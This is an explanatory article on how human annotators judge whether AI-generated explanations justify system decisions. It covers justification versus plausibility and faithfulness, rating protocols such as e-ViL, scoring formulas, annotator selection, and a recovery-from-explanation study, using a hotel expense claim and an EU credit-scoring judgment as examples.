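# Human evaluation of whether model-generated explanations justify system decisions

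## What does it mean for an explanation to justify a decision?

Many AI systems return a written reason along with their output. A system that checks news claims may give the verdict "false" and a paragraph about the evidence. One that answers questions about photographs may give the answer "yes" and a sentence about what is in the picture. Developers and researchers want to know whether such reasons are sound, and one way to find out is to show them to people and ask, roughly, whether the explanation justifies the decision.

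The *decision* is the output to be explained, such as a label, answer, verdict or score. The *explanation*, which many papers call a rationale, is the text a model produces to give reasons for the decision. The *full context* is everything a person needs to check the decision, including the input, the applicable rules and the evidence available to the system. A *justification rating* is an annotator's judgement of whether the explanation adequately supports the decision, given the full context.

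The definition has to include the full context because the same words can be a good reason in one place and a bad one in another. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, give an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the sentence "A woman is in the park", the explanation "A woman is a person" is an equally sound reason for concluding that "A person is in the park" follows and that "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction. Raters therefore need to see both sentences and the label to judge the explanation.

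### A hotel bill over the limit

Suppose a company uses a model to check expense claims. An employee submits a hotel bill for $260. Company policy limits hotel bills to $200 unless a manager has approved a higher one. The model rejects the claim and gives this explanation: "The hotel bill of $260 exceeds the $200 limit."

An annotator who sees only the rejection and that sentence will probably pass it, because the sentence is specific, the arithmetic is right, and going over a limit is a normal reason to refuse a claim. If the annotator also sees the policy and the whole file, which contains a manager's approval, the explanation is still true but no longer supports the rejection. Under this policy, a bill over the limit is grounds for refusal only when no manager has approved it. The annotator can't find this problem by rereading the sentence and has to check the file.

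If the same claim has no approval on file, the rejection is correct. This time the model's explanation is "This claim breaches company policy." That is also true, but it names no rule, amount or missing document, so it only restates the rejection. An annotator with the file open can easily work out the real grounds and may be tempted to give the explanation credit for them, but the rating is of the text, which gives none.

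Annotators would disagree about how much an explanation must include to be adequate. In the version with no approval, the sentence about the $200 limit gives only half of the case for rejection, because it doesn't mention that approval is missing. Some annotators would accept it and others would not. Camburu and colleagues graded explanations by hand and gave partial credit. An explanation that mentioned *k* of the *n* required arguments scored *k*/*n*, and one that merely repeated the input in a stock formula counted as incorrect. By that rule, the sentence about the limit would score 1/2 and "This claim breaches company policy" would score 0. An explanation like "The bill of $260 exceeds the $200 limit and the file contains no manager's approval" would get full marks.

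### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The hotel bill brings up four different questions, and people who say that an explanation is "good" may have any of them in mind.

To judge whether a decision is correct, a checker ignores the explanation and compares the decision with the rules and the evidence, or with a reference answer, which is the answer a dataset treats as correct.

A justification rating records whether the explanation supports the decision. An explanation can fail to support a correct decision, as in the version with no approval on file, where the explanation gives no reason for the decision.

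*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader. Plausibility varies with the reader. Technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may persuade a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). Similarly, a new employee might accept the sentence about the $200 limit, but a colleague who has had bills approved before might ask about the missing approval.

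*Does the explanation reflect what the system did?* Jacovi and Goldberg call this faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the reasoning process behind the model's decision. The sentence about the $200 limit may be faithful. If the checker only compared two numbers and ignored the approval, the sentence accurately describes a bad decision. Conversely, suppose the checker rejects every invoice in a foreign language, and a separate component then writes a reason in the vocabulary of the policy. For the foreign bill with no approval, that component might produce the full-mark explanation above. The decision would be correct, and the explanation would support it and convince a reader, but it would not give the reason the checker rejected the claim. The checker would also reject a $150 bill from the same hotel, even though that is under the limit.

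| Case | Decision correct? | Explanation supports it? | Convincing on its own? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on file; "exceeds the $200 limit" | No | No | Yes | Cannot tell from the file |
| No approval; "breaches company policy" | Yes | No | To some readers | Cannot tell from the file |
| No approval; "exceeds the limit and the file contains no approval" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cannot tell from the file |

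The last column is the same in every row because the file records the claim and the policy but not the checker's inner workings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human judgement of an explanation's quality therefore measures plausibility. They also argue that no test of faithfulness should use reference answers, because a wrong decision needs interpreting just as much as a right one. They warn that if a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation to be the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

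On this division, a justification rating falls under plausibility, since a person gives it by reading. It doesn't measure faithfulness, but supporting a decision is still different from being convincing. Readers are rarely wrong about whether an explanation convinces them, but they can be wrong about whether it supports the decision. If an annotator accepts the sentence about the $200 limit when the approval is in the file, a second annotator can prove the mistake by pointing to the approval. The rating measures only plausibility when the annotator skips the file or lacks the knowledge to understand it.

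Researchers sometimes also judge explanations by their usefulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility as complementary qualities, where utility means helping the reader reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

### Where the question came from

Computer-written explanations are older than neural networks. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) traces them to medical and teaching programs, most of which filled in templates. With a template, a designer decides in advance what can count as a reason. Whether a particular explanation justifies a particular decision became a pressing question when researchers began training networks to compose the text freely.

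To train such a network, Park and colleagues needed examples of people justifying specific decisions. They found hardly any, so they collected two datasets. For VQA-X, annotators explained answers to questions about photographs. For ACT-X, they completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..." for pictures of 397 activities. The resulting model first predicted an answer, then generated a justification from the image, the question and that answer. An earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), said that a justification system should discuss evidence that supports a decision. The model need not attend to the same evidence when deciding and when justifying, so a justification could support an answer without being faithful to how the model reached it.

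For the human evaluation, Park and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset that the model had answered correctly. Three judges compared each generated explanation with a human one without knowing which was which. They rated the generated explanation as good as or better than the human one in 45.1% of cases on VQA-X and 38.2% on ACT-X. This comparison does not show whether either explanation justifies the answer. The figures also exclude wrong decisions, though the researchers examined some separately, including one in which the model mistook an activity for vacuuming and wrote an explanation to match.

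Camburu and colleagues evaluated the correctness of explanations directly. They collected human explanations for a large entailment dataset and trained models to produce a label together with an explanation. BLEU, the best-known automatic score for generated text, measures word overlap with human-written references. It was not useful here because the model's explanations scored about the same as human ones (22.40, versus 22.51 for one human explanation measured against two others). The researchers then read the model's outputs for the first 100 test examples. The model had the right label for 80 of them, but only 34.68% of the explanations for those 80 were correct.

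In a second experiment in the same paper, Camburu and colleagues gave a network only the second sentence of each pair, so it could not work out how the two sentences were related. It still got 66 of 100 labels right, because certain words in this dataset tend to go with certain labels. A similar network trained to write explanations from the same half of the input scored 6.83 out of 100. It was much easier to get a label right by accident than an explanation. That gap is specific to small networks of 2018 and should not be read as a law about explanations, but it made a good case for grading explanations separately from labels.

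Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) brought the question to roughly its present form in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*. They gave the model the reference answer and had it write only the explanation, so the correctness of the decision was not a factor. Crowd workers then judged whether the explanation supported that answer in the context of the image. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark, defines an explanation as text that justifies how the inputs lead to the answer, and has annotators say whether, given the image and the question, "the explanation justif[ies] the answer".

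The terms used in these papers can confuse readers. What Marasović and colleagues call "visual plausibility" is a justification rating in the sense defined above, because workers made the judgement against the image. Their "visual fidelity" concerns whether an explanation mentions things that are absent from the image, not whether it is faithful to the model.

Large language models have since made training on human explanations unnecessary for many purposes, because one model can make a decision and then explain it on request. Herrewijnen and colleagues call these explanations self-explanations and describe them as highly plausible but questionably faithful. The same four questions apply to them.

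### A refused phone contract

People subject to automated decisions have their own reasons to want explanations checked. The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company claimed trade secrecy. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

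The Viennese court that had to enforce the order noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, indicated very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. So the explanation, if it supported anything, supported granting the contract. Anyone with both the refusal and the company's information could have seen this without knowing anything about the algorithm, and a justification rating is meant to catch this kind of failure.

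In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives a person in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A company cannot meet this duty by providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In the hotel example, that would mean telling the employee that the claim would have passed with a manager's approval, so an employee who has the approval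 could reply at once.

The words "actually applied" call for faithfulness, so a high justification rating would not by itself satisfy the Court of Justice. The ruling also does not oblige companies to have annotators rate explanations. An explanation that fails the rating can still be useful to the person affected. The employee can tell which point to dispute from the sentence about the $200 limit, but not from "This claim breaches company policy", although both fail. An auditor who finds that an explanation does not support its decision therefore still has to ask whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the decision.

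The case also shows how hard it can be to get the full context. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that CK needed at least the data used about her, the formula, the value she was assigned on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could verify this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list involves other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers such material protected must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official who checks an explanation may therefore have more information than the person it is meant for.

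## How do annotators rate an explanation?

Before 2021, most researchers who collected human ratings of explanations designed their own procedures. Some asked annotators to grade explanations and others asked them to compare explanations. The wording of the questions and the formulas for turning answers into scores also varied, so readers could not reliably compare results across systems. The benchmark *e-ViL* included a rating procedure that other researchers could reuse, and most of its steps guard against a specific problem with ratings.

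### One rating, step by step

The annotators were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A worker received a batch of ten questions about images and followed the same steps for each.

The worker first answered the question by choosing from three options, only one of which was correct. This made the worker look at the image and think about the question before reading the explanation. It also let the researchers check the workers' answers against the correct ones. Workers with too many wrong answers could not submit the batch. If a worker had only a few, the researchers dropped that worker's ratings for those questions. Three workers rated each explanation, so at least one rating usually remained, but 34 of the 3,600 model-generated explanations had no ratings left because all three workers had chosen a wrong answer.

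The filter removes careless workers, but it also removes people who reasonably disagree with the dataset's labels. When three of the researchers labelled 100 image–sentence pairs from one of the benchmark's datasets, all three agreed on only 54. Some of the difficult cases depended on whether a woman's face looked sad or how many people make a crowd. On such questions, the remaining ratings come from people who agree with the dataset's label, and they may be more willing than others to accept an explanation for it.

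After answering, the worker saw two explanations of the correct answer, one that a person had written for the original dataset and one that a model had generated. The worker did not know which was which, and the instructions said that the two were independent and that their order meant nothing. The worker rated whether each explanation justified the answer, given the image and the question, by choosing yes, weak yes, weak no or no. These options came from Marasović and colleagues.

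The researchers evaluated one model at a time, because a worker who has just read several terrible explanations from one model may be generous to a mediocre one from another. They also had every worker rate human-written explanations from the same datasets, so that workers rating different models would have a similar idea of what a good explanation looked like.

The worker then ticked any shortcomings from a list of three:

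- The explanation does not sufficiently justify the answer. "Because it's cloudy" is a poor reason for saying that the sea is not calm.
- It misdescribes the image. "There is a person riding a surfboard on a wave" is normally a good reason for the answer "surfing", but the picture might show a dog on the surfboard.
- It makes no sense, like "a man cannot be a man".

Checks in the browser blocked contradictory ratings. Workers who answered no or weak no had to tick a shortcoming, and those who answered yes could not tick any. The researchers also tried cleaning the data afterwards, for example by checking whether workers had rated the human-written explanations favourably or had given similar answers throughout. The cleaning made almost no difference, so they left it out.

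The instructions covered some points on which workers might otherwise have disagreed. Workers were to ignore small errors of grammar and style, and to treat an explanation as invalid if it only repeated or restated the answer. For example, "This claim breaches company policy" would not be a valid explanation for rejecting the hotel bill, even if it is true.

The instructions also advised workers to think of their own explanation before reading the two on the screen, and to anchor their ratings on it. Workers who do this are probably less likely to fall for a sentence that only sounds right. The drawback is that people think of different explanations. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who had labelled the same sentence pairs and written reasons for their labels. Given one label and its explanation, a classifier could tell which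 of the four had written it 57.3% of the time, against 25% by guessing. Given the average of 50 such pairs by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. The annotators had lasting habits, partly of style and partly of reasoning. One person might treat shared wording as enough to conclude that the second sentence follows from the first, while another might hold back because the second sentence adds something unsupported. The study did not test how people rate explanations, but raters who anchor on their own explanations presumably bring such habits to their ratings.

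### Turning ratings into a score

A yes counts as 1, a weak yes as 2/3, a weak no as 1/3 and a no as 0. An explanation's score is the average over its raters. Suppose three annotators rate the sentence "The hotel bill of $260 exceeds the $200 limit" as a reason for rejecting a claim with no approval on file. One says yes. Another would have liked a mention of the missing approval and says weak yes. The third thinks the omission matters more and says weak no. The score is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 2/3.

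Very different sets of ratings can give the same average:

| Three annotators' ratings | Average | Middle rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak yes, weak yes, weak yes | 2/3 | Weak yes |
| Yes, weak yes, weak no | 2/3 | Weak yes |
| Yes, yes, no | 2/3 | Yes |

An auditor would want to look into the last case, because the one annotator who said no may have noticed something in the file that the other two missed. This disagreement is visible only in the separate ratings, not in the average or the median, which *e-ViL* also reports as an alternative.

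The four options are also equally spaced, so moving from weak yes to yes adds as much to the score as moving from weak no to weak yes. The second move matters much more to someone who has to decide whether an explanation passes. For the human-written explanations in VQA-X, the dataset that Park and colleagues collected, workers answered yes in 66.3% of ratings, weak yes in 25.1%, weak no in 4.5% and no in 4.1%. The score is therefore 0.663 + (2/3 × 0.251) + (1/3 × 0.045) = 0.845. Only 8.6% of the ratings were negative, although a reader might infer about 15% from the score. Most of the lost credit comes from weak yes ratings.

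For each model and dataset, the researchers took these averages over a random sample of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly. They then multiplied the average by the model's accuracy on the task to get an overall score. The model that did best, e-UG, had an accuracy of 0.805 on VQA-X and an explanation score of 0.715, so its overall score was 0.805 × 0.715 = 0.576. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get 805 right, and the explanations for those would score 0.715 each on average, for a total of about 576 points. The explanations for the other 195 would score zero, because the formula is based on the assumption that no explanation of a wrong answer can be any good.

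The researchers multiplied the explanation score by accuracy so that a model could not get the top overall score by explaining a few answers well and getting the rest wrong. The overall score can therefore rank models differently from the explanation score. On VQA-X, a model called RVT had the second-best explanation score of the four models tested (0.671) but the worst overall score (0.460), because it had the lowest accuracy. To judge whether explanations justify decisions, it is better to look at the explanation score and accuracy separately.

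Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, used the same question and scoring on text-only tasks. They had two annotators per question instead of three, and they published the shares of yes and no answers alongside the averages. Because their system tended to write more than the systems it was compared with, they also checked whether raters gave longer explanations higher scores. The correlation between length and score was 0.21 for their system on the entailment task and similarly low on the other tasks, so length could explain only a little of the difference in scores between systems.

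### Seven ratings instead of one

When annotators answer only a single question about justification, it is hard to tell from a low score what is wrong with the explanation. The list of shortcomings helps, but *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) goes further and splits the judgement into seven ratings. The paper studies explanations of answers to commonsense questions and of entailment labels, written by crowd workers and by GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020.

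Workers first saw the explanation without the question or the answer and rated how factual it was. The options were generally false, sometimes or partially true, generally true, and "need more information to judge". If a worker chose the last option, the researchers also recorded that the explanation lacked generality, because it could not stand by itself. Workers then said whether the explanation was grammatical. After that they could not change their answers, and they saw the question and the reference answer for the remaining ratings.

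| Rating | What the worker judged | Question and answer visible? | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Whether one can tell if the statement is true without more information | No | 0.25 |
| Factuality | How true the statement is | No | 0.17 |
| Grammar | Whether it is grammatical | No | 0.31 |
| New information | Whether it adds facts or reasoning to the question and answer | Yes | 0.05 |
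| Support for the answer | Whether the new information is relevant to justifying the answer | Yes | 0.22 |
| Amount of information | Not enough, enough or too much | Yes | 0.16 |
| Acceptability | Whether the explanation is acceptable overall | Yes | – |

Workers would rate "This claim breaches company policy" as grammatical but needing more information. Once they saw the decision, they would probably say that the sentence adds nothing new, so the form would skip the ratings for support and amount. The ratings would therefore show that the sentence is a restatement, whereas a single question would only record that it failed. But "The hotel bill of $260 exceeds the $200 limit" would also lose credit for generality, because nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether the bill was $260. Generality is a reasonable test for an explanation of a commonsense answer like "people keep lanterns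 at home", but a poor one for an explanation that has to cite the facts of one case.

The last column gives Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two ratings rise and fall together, from –1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. All are low. The correlation for support for the answer, which is closest to what a justification rating measures, was only 0.22, lower than the 0.31 for grammar.

The figures for grammar and support don't establish that people care more about grammar than about reasons. Wiegreffe and colleagues pooled explanations from five sources, including CoS-E, a human-written dataset full of ungrammatical fragments that workers also found unacceptable. That probably raised the figure for grammar. For the commonsense questions, workers rated support only for explanations they had already judged to contain new information. This left many bare restatements out of the calculation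 and may have lowered the figure for support. The researchers also collected the acceptability ratings in a separate run, partly from different workers, and disagreement between workers weakens any correlation.

Even so, figures this low mean that a general acceptability rating can't replace a rating of support. The figure for new information is only 0.05. About 55% of the ratings of GPT-3's explanations for commonsense answers recorded new information, while about 75% of the acceptability ratings were positive. So workers accepted a fair number of explanations that at least one annotator thought added nothing. Those explanations should have failed under *e-ViL*'s rule against restatements. Comparing two pass rates therefore requires knowing which rules the annotators were given.

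Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, used a shorter list of criteria: grammar, support for the answer, and whether the explanation would apply to similar cases. Each sentence in their study had a blank to fill. In one, a bookcase won't go through a door because "the _ was not narrow enough", and the right answer is "bookcase". The explanations were general rules with X and Y in place of the two options. Raters put the options back in and judged whether the rule explained why the answer was right. For the bookcase sentence, GPT-3 wrote, "If X is not narrow enough, then Y can't get through." The rule is grammatical, but it fails whichever option X stands for: either the door can't get through because the bookcase is too wide, or the bookcase can't get through because the door is too wide. If raters gave only a single score for quality, they could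 let the fluent wording make up for the faulty rule.

### Who gets to rate

Wiegreffe and colleagues had workers take an exam before they could rate explanations. The exam had three practice items in the same format as the real task, with up to 18 questions, some of which appeared only after certain answers. The researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. The 17 people who took the first version scored between 5 and 14 out of 18, with a median of 11. The researchers read through the answers to choose workers. Most of those they chose had scored 11 or more, so they made 11 the pass mark from then on. For the entailment task, workers also had to pass a second test by answering at least 7 of 8 questions about entailment correctly.

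Even the best candidate disagreed with the researchers on 4 of the 18 questions, and a typical one disagreed on 7. Some of these differences were surely mistakes, but the researchers themselves called some of the questions ambiguous. The exam therefore selects people who rate the way the researchers do, as well as people who are careful. The researchers later removed workers whose absence substantially improved agreement among the rest and had others redo their work, which also favored people who rate alike.

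Saha and colleagues tested only whether workers could do the underlying task. Workers had three attempts to fill in the blanks correctly in all eight sentences. A test like this shows that a worker understands the sentences, but not how strictly they will judge reasons. Someone auditing expense claims would ideally have annotators decide a few claims, to check that they can apply the policy, and then rate a few explanations, including one that is true and convincing but overlooks an approval in the file.

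### Absolute ratings, head-to-head choices and rankings

So far the annotators have mostly rated each explanation on its own, which researchers call absolute rating. They can instead choose the better of two explanations or rank several.

Of these methods, only an absolute rating shows whether an explanation passes. Its weakness is that strictness varies between annotators and between groups of annotators. Majumder and colleagues re-evaluated several models that *e-ViL* had evaluated, using the same question and scoring. On VCR, a dataset of questions about film scenes, e-UG's explanations scored 65.1 out of 100 in the original study and 75.1 in the new one. Those from Park and colleagues' model rose from 52.7 to 73.9, so the gap between the two models shrank from 12.4 points to 1.2. The annotators and the sample of questions were both different, and either could explain the changes. An organisation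 that audits its system every year therefore can't assume that a ten-point rise means better explanations unless it also has the new annotators rate some of last year's.

Asking annotators to choose between two explanations avoids part of this problem, because a strict annotator and a lenient one can still agree on which is better. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed workers the question, the reference answer and two explanations. Workers could pick one, pick one but say it was close, or call the two equally good or equally bad. Separating the last two options matters because a plain "tie" could mean either.

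The same researchers also had workers rate the explanations for acceptability, and the results differed considerably from the head-to-head comparisons. For the entailment task, workers preferred the human-written explanation in 49.6% of comparisons and GPT-3's in 40.7%, but about 85% of the acceptability ratings were positive for the human-written explanations and only about half for GPT-3's. For the commonsense questions, workers preferred one set of human-written explanations about as often as GPT-3's (44.5% to 45.7%), but about 75% of GPT-3's acceptability ratings were positive, compared with about 55% for the human-written set. Workers can prefer one explanation to another even when both are acceptable or both are unacceptable. A system can therefore win many comparisons by improving on explanations that were already acceptable, and still often produce unacceptable ones.

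Saha and colleagues' results also show that comparing two explanations doesn't establish whether either is good. In one experiment, they changed the examples they gave GPT-3 before it explained difficult sentences. On support for the answer, one version won 20% of comparisons, the other won 18%, and 62% were ties. They suspected that the versions differed so little because both produced poor explanations. Human explanations of difficult sentences clearly beat GPT-3's, but when annotators rated the human ones by themselves, only about two thirds were acceptably general.

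When annotators rate two explanations of the same answer, researchers can work out a comparison afterwards. *e-ViL* does this with its pairs of human-written and generated explanations. A generated explanation gets 1 if the worker rated it at least as high as the human-written one, and 0 otherwise. A strict worker who gives both a weak no and a lenient worker who gives both a yes therefore contribute the same result, although their average scores would be 1/3 and 1. A drawback is that two failures also count as 1, but researchers can still identify these cases from the original ratings. If they collect only preferences, they can't work out how many explanations would have passed.

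Annotators can also rank more than two explanations. Ranking four settles six pairwise comparisons at once, so rankings are efficient for choosing between systems. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the explanations are, and the top one may still be bad. Sun had annotators rank explanations by overall quality and also rate them from 1 to 7 on separate criteria. One criterion, coverage, is close to a justification rating, since a middling score means that the explanation gives a reason for the prediction but misses the main one. The score descriptions cover the overlapping ranges 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so a 3 may mean "very bad" or "OK, but not good enough", and two annotators who both give a 3 may disagree about the explanation.

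Absolute ratings are better for an explanation audit, because the auditor needs to know how many explanations fail to support the decisions they explain. Head-to-head comparisons are more useful to a developer choosing between two versions of a system.

### Protocols from 2026

Recent protocols use many of the same precautions, with more rating scales and tighter control over what annotators see and when. *VisExMEM* (2026) evaluated systems that assess image-text pairs and explain their assessments. For each of 300 pairs, three annotators saw explanations from four systems, labelled A to D in an order that hid which system was which. They rated every explanation from 1 to 5 for the correctness of its diagnosis, its grounding in the image, its clarity and its usefulness, and flagged any unsupported factual content. Some systems also pointed to regions of the image as evidence. Annotators saw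 these regions only after finishing the first ratings, which they could no longer change. They then rated whether each region was in the right place and whether it was enough to support the claim.

The lock serves the same purpose as the two-part form that Wiegreffe and colleagues used. A highlighted region can make a vague sentence look well supported, and an annotator who has seen the highlight can't go back to judging the sentence without it. The four explanations appear side by side, whereas *e-ViL* showed workers only one model at a time. This makes the comparison more direct, since the same person judges all four systems on the same image. However, a system's ratings may depend on the other three, so they might change if one of those were replaced with a stronger or weaker system.

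Protocols also differ in what they tell annotators about the decision. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), three researchers rated explanations of image classifications on nine scales, each from 1 to 5. The screen showed the predicted label in green if it was correct and in red if it was wrong. Annotators therefore didn't have to work out the answer themselves. But they knew whether the label was correct before reading the explanation, and a red label may well lower ratings on scales unrelated to correctness.

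*ViStep-RL* (2026), by contrast, hid the final answer from annotators. The study concerned AI agents that work through long tasks with images and store records as they go. Three annotators looked at the task, the images, the agent's tool outputs and the log of its records, then answered three yes-or-no questions. One question was whether the records the agent retrieved before its decision were enough to determine the answer. Each criterion counted as met if at least two annotators said yes. The annotators also rated from 1 to 5 how much the log would help a reader check the answer.

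These annotators judged a log rather than a written explanation, but the same idea applies. People who know that the hotel claim was rejected can easily read "The hotel bill of $260 exceeds the $200 limit" as leading to that result. If they saw only that sentence and the policy, and had to decide the claim themselves, they would notice that they needed to know whether a manager had approved the bill. Hiding the decision makes it harder for annotators to fill in missing steps by working backwards from the result. This would not work for the many explanations that state the decision in the text.

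In *Vichara* (2026), a system predicts and explains the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts, and evaluators rate its explanations on three 5-point scales. One scale, called linking, measures how well the facts and legal reasoning in the explanation connect to the predicted outcome. A 1 means no connection or a serious inconsistency, a 3 means some connection with gaps, and a 5 means a "strong and coherent justification that clearly supports the predicted decision". Because each number has its own description, evaluators have less room to apply their own standards than they do with "weak yes" and "weak no". However, the descriptions don't cover whether the reasons are true. An explanation that misstates a date or overlooks an earlier ruling could still connect well to its outcome and get a 5 from an evaluator who doesn't check it against the case file.

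## What changes when annotators see the full context instead of the explanation alone?

Annotators who see the full context can catch mistakes that the explanation alone doesn't reveal. The simplest is a false claim about the input. In the surfing example from *e-ViL*, the explanation mentions a person on a surfboard, but the picture shows a dog. The error is obvious from the picture, but an annotator who sees only the explanation has no reason to object.

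A model can write a reason like this without making much use of the picture, because people, waves and surfboards go with surfing. *e-ViL* found that many human-written explanations in VQA-X are also easy to guess from the answer, such as "Because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" for the answer "surfing". When such a generic reason happens to be true of the picture, an annotator who checks it will find nothing wrong and should probably pass it. The problem shows up only across cases. If a model gives nearly the same sentence for fifty surfing pictures, including the one with the dog, it is probably describing surfing in general.

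Omitted evidence is harder to notice because everything in the explanation may be true, as with the hotel bill and the manager's approval. *e-ViL* ran into this problem in building a dataset called e-SNLI-VE from existing sentence pairs, for which Camburu and colleagues had collected explanations. The first sentence of each pair was a photograph's caption, and the new dataset replaced it with the photograph itself. One caption was "A man and woman getting married", and the statement to assess was "A man and woman inside a church". The original label was neutral because the caption doesn't show whether they were in a church. Other captions of the same photograph mention sunlight and an open-air wedding, which make the statement false. An explanation like "Not every wedding takes place in a church" would be good for someone who had only the first caption, but wrong for someone who could see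 the photograph.

When crowd workers relabelled the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets with the photographs in view, they changed 39% of the labels. The researchers also checked the original explanations against the photographs and judged 36% incorrect, 22% correct but clearly not the best available, and 42% good. Missing information doesn't account for all the bad explanations. Some discussed the caption's wording, for example by calling two phrases synonyms, and others were presumably poor from the start.

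### Working out the decision from the explanation

Researchers sometimes deliberately show annotators an explanation without the decision and ask them to infer the decision. If annotators can't, the explanation is probably missing a step or contradicts itself. The study of agents' records in the previous section hid the final answer but showed the evidence. The studies below also hide most or all of the evidence.

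*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. For each claim, PolitiFact publishes a report that ends with a summary of the reasons for its verdict. In the study's data, the reports averaged 904 words and the summaries 89. The researchers trained two systems to build an explanation by picking four sentences from the report. One learned only to pick sentences that resembled PolitiFact's summary, and the other learned to predict the verdict at the same time.

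Annotators saw the claim and one explanation, but not the report. They had to judge the claim true or false, or say they had too little information. Two annotators judged each explanation.

| Outcome | Human summary | System trained on summaries | System trained on summaries and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the correct verdict | 40.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| Both lacked information | 6.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
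| Both chose the wrong verdict | 6.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| They disagreed | 46.8% | 40.0% | 42.5% |

The human summaries did best, but even they led both annotators to the correct verdict only 40.3% of the time. One reason is that the dataset's creators had deleted every sentence containing the verdict or a similar word, which kept annotators from copying the verdict but may also have removed the argument. For example, PolitiFact gave a half-true rating to the claim that over half of more than 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The remaining summary contains only a question about how the politician did on his numbers and a restatement of the claim, so nobody could recover the verdict from it.

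The system trained on both tasks did better on this claim. It picked a sentence reporting that 699,924 trial modifications had been cancelled, slightly more than half. A reader would probably conclude that the claim is true, but would need the report to find out whether a cancelled trial counts as a default and why PolitiFact rated the claim only half-true. Annotators probably also disagreed partly because they had to call a half-true claim either true or false. They could also choose from PolitiFact's six verdicts, but they struggled to tell them apart.

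Recovery rates also depend on who is reading. A smaller study, *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021), tested whether automatic editing improved extracted explanations. Two annotators assigned verdicts from 30 explanations of each type. On PolitiFact claims, one annotator's accuracy fell from 80% with the unedited explanations to 67% with the edited ones, while the other's rose from 44% to 56%. The sample is too small and the two results too inconsistent to show whether the editing helped. Both annotators found at least 16% of the explanations insufficient.

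### The system's answer or the right answer?

A recovery rate can measure how often readers reach the system's answer or how often they reach the correct one, and the two answers differ when the system is wrong. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) reports both rates. The models wrote out step-by-step reasoning about an image before answering a question. Five annotators each read 50 questions, 250 in total, with the model's reasoning, and had to answer from that text alone, without the image or any outside information.

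The annotators' answers matched the model's on 86.2% of the questions and the reference answer on 69.5%. The model itself was right on 75.9%. Annotators were right and agreed with the model on at most 69.5% of the questions, so they were wrong and agreed with it on at least 86.2 − 69.5 = 16.7%. The model was wrong on 24.1% of the questions, so in at least about 70% of those cases, annotators who had read its reasoning gave the same wrong answer.

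If the reasoning misreports a number on a sign, even a careful reader without the image has to accept the number. Some annotators may also have copied the answer, since step-by-step reasoning often ends with its conclusion. For an audit, the more useful figure is the 13.8% of cases in which people read the reasoning and reached a different answer from the model's. Some of these disagreements will be due to readers' mistakes, especially as only one person read each text, but others will be due to explanations that don't lead to the decision.

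In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) withheld even the question from annotators. They studied model judges, which are language models that assess the output of other models. Each judge compared two responses to the same instruction on criteria such as relevance and truthfulness. For each criterion, it chose response A, response B or a tie and gave a reason. The researchers also had people make the same comparisons with access to the instruction and both responses, and counted a judge's verdict as wrong if it differed from the human one.

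The benchmark covers seven languages, and the researchers tested whether people could recover verdicts in English, Norwegian and Urdu. Two annotators per language, all members of the research team, read explanations without the instruction or the responses and chose A, B, tie or "can't tell". The sample had 390 explanations by model judges and, as a check on the method, 75 by people. The annotators recovered the verdict from 99% of the human explanations. On the 135 judge explanations that both annotators in a language read, they gave the same answer 92% of the time.

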